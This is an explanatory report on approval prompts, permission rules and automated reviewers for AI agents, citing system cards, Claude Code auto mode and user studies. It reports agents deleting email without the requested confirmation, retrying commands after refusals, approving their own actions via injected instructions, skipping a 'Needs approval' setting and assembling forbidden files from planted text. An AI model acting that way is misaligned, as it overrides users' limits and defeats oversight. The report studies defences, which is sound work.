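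An agent could score 100% on this test by asking before every click. OpenAI has since begun to treat needless questions as a fault too. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a March 2026 model, includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in the tests for deceptive behaviour.

OpenAI combines training with a written confirmation policy for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The policy is included in the model's instructions and lists when the agent must pause, such as before purchases and certain messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks in workplace software for email, sales and project management. The testers made the tasks deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often each model caused harm.

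| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the harms tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It made less difference to Astra, which was already much more careful, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. The policy may work better on purchases because they have an obvious moment at which to stop and ask, whereas a leak can happen during an ordinary step, such as pasting a customer's details into a shared document. OpenAI does not test this explanation.

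These percentages come from tasks designed to cause mistakes, so everyday rates are probably much lower. They also can't be compared with the 91% for ChatGPT agent, because they measure harmful outcomes, not how often the agent asked a question. But Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests even with the policy in place, so a company that can't tolerate such a transaction needs something stronger than a well-trained model with good instructions.

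Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI lets organisations control which websites and programs Astra may use and when a person must confirm a consequential action.

Google is also concerned about irreversible actions. Its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* gives the example of a model that misreads a web page or the user's goal and clicks the wrong button. In Google's interface for developers, a separate safety check can mark a proposed action as needing the user's confirmation. The developer's software then has to ask the user, so the check's effectiveness depends on how well the developer designs that prompt.

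### When an agent forgets to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" on her email, but it began deleting her messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue's instruction to the agent was text that the model read along with everything else. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software may replace the earlier part with a summary. Yue thought her large inbox had triggered this and the summary had left out her instruction. Even if the instruction remains in the text, the model may misjudge whether it applies or give more weight to the goal of clearing the inbox.

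With an enforced approval gate, the software would have held each deletion until she approved it, regardless of what the model retained. OpenAI's confirmation policy is also an instruction, though OpenAI includes it by default and trains its models to follow it. This training makes lapses less common but does not rule them out.

An agent's behaviour after a refusal also matters. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model called Auto-review can block risky commands and tell the agent not to try anything substantially similar. When OpenAI tested how agents respond, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, while Astra never did. But in another test, where the obstacle was an ordinary warning such as "access denied", Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI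 had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

A person who refuses one action may therefore see a variation of it a minute later. If the consultant stops the agent from emailing a file to the wrong client, for example, the agent might share a link to the file instead. The software could prevent this by blocking that file from going to that client by any route for the rest of the task.

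### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, is an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its software passes every action through an "action guard" before running it, and uses a model only for doubtful cases. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to claim back a train fare on her company's expenses website. The agent first scrolls down the page to find the form. Scrolling is always reversible, so the software lets the agent do it without asking anyone.

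Next the agent clicks a button. A click may be irreversible, depending on the button, so the software sends the proposed click and the history of the task to a second language model, which acts as a judge. The judge checks whether the action could affect someone's safety, privacy or data, be hard to undo, or affect other people. It should require approval if any of these is true or if the answer is unclear. The judge should let through a click on "Show more", which only changes what is on the screen. The employee should get a prompt before a click on "Submit claim", because that sends a form, which is one of the examples in the judge's instructions.

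The agent also has to upload the receipt. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the software asks the employee without consulting the judge.

Actions labelled "always" or "never" form a list, and the judge applies a principle to everything in between. This division is sensible because software can recognise every upload and knowing that an action is an upload is enough to tell that something will leave the computer, whereas a list that covered clicks would have to name every button on the internet. The list also limits the harm if someone misleads the judge, because the judge can't approve an upload.

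The list can fail because each label covers a type of action, regardless of what the agent does with it. Uploading a train ticket produces the same prompt as uploading a client's tax return, so an employee who has approved twenty tickets may approve the tax return out of habit. Mistakes in the "never" group are worse because nobody looks at those actions. A developer might put opening a web page in that group because it is usually harmless, but opening a link in an email may confirm a subscription, and a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Magentic-UI reduces this risk with a separate list of approved websites, and the agent must ask before it visits any other.

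The judge can fail because it has to predict what a click will do. A button labelled "Continue" may show the next page or complete a purchase. Prompt injection can also mislead the judge. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that one malicious instruction might hijack both an agent and the model monitoring it.

A judge can also be too cautious. Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six of them thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding something to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Two thought the number of approvals was about right, and two preferred more than were necessary. Participants wanted to be asked about payments, emails and subscriptions. Four also wanted a third option besides approving and refusing, presumably to correct the agent and let it carry on.

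Several participants wanted the agent to ask more questions about their needs, such as what their budget was or whether they were vegan. These questions help the agent get the task right, while approval prompts are meant to prevent harm. OpenAI's newer models make this distinction less clear. In its developer guide, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption. Too many of these questions could add to approval fatigue.

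Magentic-UI also withstood all 24 adversarial scenarios that Mozannar and colleagues tested with its default settings, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. This is good evidence for the product as a whole but weaker evidence for the action guard, because the agent also worked in an isolated environment without the user's passwords. In one scenario, the agent asked permission to read a private security key, but it could not find the key even if the user said yes, because the file was outside that environment.

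With the protections switched off, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private keys, and to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. An approval gate therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. If an agent controls the browser its user approves actions in, it may be able to click "approve" itself.

### Repeated prompts or a reviewer nobody can see

Magentic-UI's developers chose the labels, so every user gets the same ones. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined systems that let users set their own rules. They reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from academic papers, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

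The proposals differ first in how a user states a rule. For example, a traveller might want an agent to give her passport number only to airlines.

| How the system gets the rule | The rule for the passport number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses from a menu | "Always", "once" or "never" share it | No option fits what she wants |
| She writes a sentence | "Only give it to airlines" | A model may misunderstand which sites count |
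| She writes a structured rule | Share it only with the sites on this list | She has to write the list and keep it up to date |
| A model predicts it | Sharing is fine because she asked for a flight | She may not know what the model assumed |

Six of the 21 systems accept rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the user's request or the situation, without asking her for anything. Both methods save the user effort, but they shift the judgement from enforcing the rules to working out what they are. If a model wrongly adds a travel blog to the list of airlines allowed to receive a passport number, software that enforces the list perfectly will still send the number to the blog.

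The systems also differ in how they enforce a rule. Michael and Roesner found that in 12 of the 21, either ordinary code checks each action or the user decides, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In others, a model judges whether the action complies or writes the code that checks it. Eleven of the 21 express their rules formally, so software can check them for consistency. None combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement, but Michael and Roesner think such a system is achievable because several proposals already combine two of the three.

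The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and a model that approves actions without the user seeing it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted the user before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without prompting them.

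The clearest case of hidden review involved Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. For each Gmail action, a user could choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

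Creating a draft without asking is reasonable because the user has requested it, nobody else receives it, and she can delete it. Few people would object if an automated reviewer made this choice openly. But the setting was supposed to trigger a prompt, and a user who relies on that can't tell which other actions the reviewer might approve. She could rule out automatic approval only by stopping Claude from using the tool altogether. This is the reverse of the Uber case, because the setting implied that a person would decide when sometimes no person was asked.

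Codex handled this better because its automatic review was off by default and users could switch it on and off. But the setting covered every tool in a session, so a user couldn't let the reviewer approve file changes and still approve emails herself. Without adding any prompts, a product could let users make that choice for each tool and record whether a person or a model approved each action.

Users also need to be able to change or revoke permissions after granting them, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this. Commercial products generally did better on this than the academic systems. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, however, a user who had granted access to a folder could not withdraw it from that session within the app, even if she came back to the session later.

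Michael and Roesner could see only how the commercial agents behaved and not how they worked inside, and companies change these products often, so particular faults may already be gone. The choice between many prompts and an automated reviewer remains. (The next section follows it in Claude Code, which began with prompts and later added a reviewer.)

### Twenty purchases under the limit

All these systems mainly judge one action at a time. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order of checks. The software first checks whether a rule forbids the action, then whether a rule allows it, and asks a person if no rule applies. Because the prohibitions come first, a rule that allows emails to colleagues can't override one that forbids sending the payroll file.

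Suppose a small firm lets its agent spend up to $50 per purchase on office supplies without asking. The agent makes twenty purchases of $45 each. Each is within the limit, so the software approves them all, and the firm spends $900 without anyone seeing a prompt. As with the split invoice in the first section, this can happen without anyone intending it.

Lowering the limit to $40 would catch these purchases, but not twenty-five purchases of $36, which also total $900. A limit low enough to catch every such series would require approval for purchases as small as a box of pens.

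A cumulative limit deals with the total directly. The software keeps a running sum S of what the agent has spent since a person last approved a purchase, and holds the next purchase, of price x, if

x > 50 or S + x > 200

The first four purchases bring the sum to $180. The fifth would bring it to $225, so the software asks for approval. The agent can't spend more than $200 between approvals, however it divides its spending. For actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", Huang and Zhou recommend budget caps like this one and limits on how often an agent can use a service.

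The prompt for the fifth purchase should show the four before it. Someone who sees only another $45 order has little reason to refuse. (Experiments on approvals that miss what happened in earlier steps come in a later section.)

The firm also has to decide whose purchases count towards the total. If five agents each have a $200 budget and each makes four purchases of $45, the firm has again spent $900 without a prompt. Attaching the limit to the company card is safer, because all the agents then draw on the same budget. A daily limit has a similar gap, because four $45 purchases a day come to $5,400 over a 30-day month. The software should also count a commitment at its full cost, since a subscription at $45 a month costs $540 a year.

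The same method works for actions without a price. A firm could let an agent send ten emails a day to new recipients, or delete ten files, before it has to ask. If software had limited Yue's agent to ten deletions, she would have lost at most ten messages, even though the model had lost the instruction to ask.

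## Claude Code: from approving every action to an automated reviewer

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. It reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Originally it asked permission for almost everything except reading. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records that users had to approve commands, file edits and any reading outside the folder where the agent started. A developer who wanted one bug fixed could get a prompt for each edited file and each test run.

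In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second language model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called it a research preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on several paid plans. A later version made it the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow, although its published evidence concerns only Claude Code.

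### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Users who were tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, but they had to configure it for each new capability. Or they could switch the prompts off, which left nothing to stop a mistake. Anthropic's incident log included an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another that attempted changes to a live database.

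Many users chose fewer checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule approving some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It also reports that 62% of users had worked with all prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

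Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month before auto mode, found that people choose to see fewer approval prompts as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

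Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The interruptions show that users were following the work, but not that they were watching for danger.

The study also covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It estimates that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call from the surrounding text and sometimes inferred that a person was involved when none was, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit. That figure also counts any kind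 of involvement, not only approval of the action.

### What auto mode checks

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why her invoices show the wrong date. The agent reads the code and edits two files without review, because reading changes nothing and she can restore the old version of an edited file. It then runs the tests with a shell command, which the second model, called the classifier, must first allow. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

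| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Usually runs without review |
| Editing files in the project folder | Runs without review, except for certain settings files |
| A command that a user's narrow "allow" rule covers | Usually runs without review |
| Other shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks it |
| Anything that matches a user's "ask" rule | A person must approve it |
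| Anything that matches a user's "deny" rule | The software blocks it |

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block the action, it checks the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

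The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the file and web content because attackers can hide instructions there. The classifier is therefore more independent than the employee in the refund example, who might see only the agent's summary, but it also has less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

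According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a general request does not authorise a specific risky step. For example, a request to tidy a project does not permit the agent to overwrite the code's shared history unless the user asks for exactly that. By default, auto mode blocks sending confidential data outside even if the user requests it, so she has to leave auto mode or send the data herself.

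When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action. If nobody is available to answer, the action does not run. A user who wants to be asked earlier can write an "ask" rule, such as one for publishing code.

She can also type "don't publish anything yet", and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block publishing. But the instruction can get lost in a long conversation, which is what Summer Yue thought had happened to hers. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for a firm limit.

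Without "ask" rules, the user is now asked mainly about actions the classifier has repeatedly refused. If the classifier wrongly allows a harmful action, the user is not asked about it.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic supported the new default with a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. Each tester worked on code in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

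The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and approved six that a tester had blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the testers' review with auto mode would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%.

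The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve without reading can reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may account for some of the drop.

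The artificial setting probably lowered the human score, because a tester lost nothing by approving a destructive command, while a developer may be more careful with a year of her own work. The published results also omit how many harmless actions each side blocked in the study, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it has a commercial reason to let run without interruption.

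These are good reasons to repeat the test independently, but the gap is large. Even if real developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would catch only about 54%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it would have let 11% of the commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode. People working on live databases may have preferred manual approval, and their mistakes do more damage. A model graded the sessions, and because all of them had been flagged, the percentages don't show how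 often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### The automated reviewer's own errors

For its March report, Anthropic collected 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The collection also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

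Anthropic could have had fewer misses by using only the quick first check, which missed just 6.6% of these actions but blocked far more harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that difficulty. Its stress test, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for maintenance work, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, in which permitted and forbidden targets look alike. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

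Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were file edits that auto mode does not send to the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did evaluate and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limit of what the user had authorised and Anthropic used mistakes from ordinary work. They also tested one model on simulated systems in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and added many rules, so the current rates may differ.

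AmPermBench had no human reviewers, so it does not show that people would do better. But a user might well catch these mistakes, because she knows which jobs are hers, while the classifier has to infer that from her wording.

Miss rates are lower for deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off.

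### What a prompt is worth

Under the rule in the first section, a check prevents an expected loss of p·d·L per action. As a made-up example, suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and each harmful action costs $10,000 (L = $10,000). Without a check, the expected loss is $10 per action.

| Reviewer | Catch rate d | Loss prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 |
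| All testers | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Auto mode, same commands | 89% | $8.90 |

If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, 50 cents pays for 30 seconds of it. Prompting even a tired reviewer is therefore worth the cost if she answers in five seconds and rarely refuses a good action. But few actions can do $10,000 of damage. If the loss is $100, prompting a reviewer with the testers' average catch rate is worth 1.4 cents, which pays for less than a second of her time.

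Adding a human prompt to every action that auto mode allows would be worth even less. The testers caught six commands that auto mode missed, out of 1,053, so with the $10,000 loss the extra prompts would prevent about 6 cents of loss per action, enough to pay for three or four seconds of a reviewer's time.

The value of auto mode's check also depends on the kind of action. AmPermBench's overall miss rate implies a catch rate of 19%, which would lower the $8.90 to $1.90. Someone who gives an agent vague instructions about shared systems therefore gets much less protection than the tester study suggests.

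False alarms matter too when harmful actions are rare. At the assumed rate, ten in 10,000 actions would be harmful. With Anthropic's March error rates, the classifier would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable because after a wrong block, the agent usually just has to try again. If each block instead prompted the user for approval, the user would soon learn that the right answer is nearly always yes.

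### Has approval become nominal?

Anthropic's figures can be read as evidence that human involvement has become nominal when people are asked to approve each action. By August the approval rate was 97%, which Anthropic took to suggest that many people click through by reflex.

The approval rate is the weakest part of that case. As in the refund example, few refusals may mean that the agent is rarely wrong. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who refused all of them could still approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse.

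The alternative reading is that Claude Code asked people too often and gave them too little information. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. A plan comes before the work starts and concerns choices the user understands, while a permission prompt may show one line of code in the middle of a long job. But many users presumably reject safe plans because they want something done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure what share of unsafe plans they catch.

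*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the point about information. It analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and finds that users can't reliably tell what a tool call will do. But many users could evidently recognise the damage once it had happened. In the reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. The true share is probably lower, because people who never noticed any harm would not have filed a report.

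The tester study suggests that the frequency of prompts is only part of the explanation. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which fatigue from that session can hardly explain. They may not have understood the commands, may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, or may not have cared about a test environment. Asking less often would probably help, but not enough if the prompts stayed the same.

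Fewer prompts would at least leave users time to read more detailed ones. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage data, an agent that asked only about those would prompt its user about four times in 500 actions. Each prompt could show which files would be deleted, whether a copy exists and who else uses them. The share of irreversible actions will be higher for an agent that mostly sends emails, and some reversible actions also need human approval.

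The choice between the two readings affects what a developer should do. If people are simply bad at this job, the developer should give it to a classifier. If the prompts were at fault, people might do well on a small number of important actions. Anthropic compared auto mode with the frequent prompts it was replacing, so its study can't distinguish between these explanations. (The next section turns to experiments on interfaces and standing rules.)

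Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The tester study supports that argument, but it isn't a reason to avoid requiring approval for some actions. Like the supervisor agents that the ICO described, a classifier doesn't count as human involvement in data protection law.

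Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice depends on people checking those changes more carefully than the testers checked the planted commands.

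## Experiments on what people approve

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study, who missed most of the dangerous commands, all got the same kind of approval prompt. In one of two later experiments, some participants set standing rules before the agent started work. In the other, the researchers varied what the prompt showed.

### A day of 18 actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the United States who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted the inbox, arranged a trip to the airport, and finished the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach. In these, the assistant tried to phone the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy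 a $25 lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions, but the method of control differed:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, a language model that let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the person.
- 35 people set standing rules beforehand, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. A rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell into none of these categories and ran automatically.

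| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so no group reached a high blocking rate by refusing everything.

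The experiment provides little evidence about how well automated reviewers catch overreach, because the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the person. The automated reviewer removed eight harmless prompts, but its group blocked no more overreach than the people who saw all 18. The session lasted 11 minutes, so there may have been little approval fatigue to relieve.

### Why the rules settled so little

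The 35 people with standing rules set 140 of them, and 114 said "ask". Only ten said "allow" and 16 said "never".

Together, these participants faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. Their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. They had explicitly approved about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

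The 67% approval rate is somewhat misleading, because the strictest people may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. For example, of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 12 (35%) let the assistant read their private messages. Of the 35 people with standing rules, ten had chosen "never" for private information, two had chosen "allow", and 17 of the other 23 said yes when asked. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 of these 35 people (54%).

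Yan can't say why they approved more. Perhaps people who have asked to be consulted already feel protected and relax when the prompt arrives. The groups also differed in several ways at once, including the timing and number of prompts, so the experiment compares whole designs. Also, 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, which weakens the comparison. But the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants who were randomly assigned at the start.

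Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride, and an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything legitimate. But participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

People who want to be asked about an action have not yet decided whether they will approve it. Before the simulated day, Yan showed participants examples similar to the later actions. Participants who had answered "never" to an example later got a prompt for the matching action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24.

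But overreach is not always harmful, because Yan counts any action that the task did not call for, even if the user would welcome it. All 31 people whose rules produced a prompt about phoning the airport approved the call, and some may have considered it a favour. The 20-point gap therefore shows that more unrequested actions went ahead, but not that people made that many more mistakes. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at stake. The 24 reversals are better evidence of a problem, though some of those people may have had good reasons to change their minds.

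Narrower rules might let users decide more in advance. For example, a user could allow rides up to $40 and block optional extras. Yan suggests that software could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, then propose a rule for that recipient for the user to confirm.

A real product would also have to assign each tool to a category to apply the right rule. Yan did this by hand for the experiment, so the participants' rules never missed an action. In a separate test, a language model assigned the categories from the tools' descriptions, and a "never" rule would have let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

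People can also decide in advance by agreeing on a plan for the task. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of oversight with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but participants did not improve as much at stopping the ones that still occurred.

### An email that passes every check

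Yan's participants could judge each action from its description, but some harm is visible only across several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has an agent check a firm's supplier invoices and allows it to send the firm's outside auditor "summary totals only".

1. The agent reads the invoices and a vendor's note, in which an attacker has planted instructions.
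2. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user wanted to email the auditor the totals, but the agent created a file that contains every row. It did not need approval to create the file. The approval prompt for the email shows the correct address and an ordinary file name, so a reviewer who sees only this last step can't detect the mistake, however carefully she reads.

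Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that connects these steps. The software keeps its own record of what the agent reads, writes and shares, and does not rely on the agent's account. When the agent builds a new file z from files z₁ to zₖ, the record keeps all of their sources:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources behind file z. For report.csv, that set includes the raw invoice rows. The prompt shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the restriction, and can open the recorded steps to check.

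A list of sources is not enough for this, because correct totals also come from the raw rows. The record has to show what the agent did with those rows, as in the example, where one entry records that the agent selected raw rows. If the prompt showed only where the data came from, reviewers might refuse good reports or learn to ignore the warning.

### Four prompts and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

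| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

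People who saw the combined consequence approved less than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw only a short description. Out of 120 unsafe requests, participants approved 66 with the short description, 52 with the exact details, 39 when the prompt also included the restriction and the log, and 29 with the combined consequence. Most of this drop, 27 of the 37 approvals, came from giving reviewers more information.

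The last two prompts contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the value of organising those facts. After adjustment, participants approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the combined consequence than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organising the facts may not have helped. The evidence for giving reviewers more information is therefore much stronger than the evidence for presenting it this way. The experiment also can't separate the value of the log from that of the restriction, because both appeared in the same prompt.

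Stating the consequence saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval for this difference only just excludes zero. Decisions still took twice as long as with the short description, and participants refused more of the good requests.

Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 requests, ten of which are unsafe, and the rates from the experiment apply. Stating the combined consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description would. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and spend nearly five more hours on the reviews. That could be worthwhile for large payments to new suppliers, but hardly for routine emails.

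The rates would probably be different in practice. Half the requests participants saw were unsafe, so they had reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a hundred might approve more requests, both safe and unsafe, which would reduce both the benefit and the number of wrong refusals.

Stating the combined consequence did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the statement. The numbers are small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

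The software can also use its record to block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test, blocking reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer good tasks out of 120. When part of the record was missing, the software caught 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and the agent completed 77% of good tasks. Blocking works best for restrictions that software can check against a complete record, and it leaves the reviewer more time for unclear cases.

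### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. The researchers didn't observe them at work, so we can't tell which answer is closer to their behaviour.

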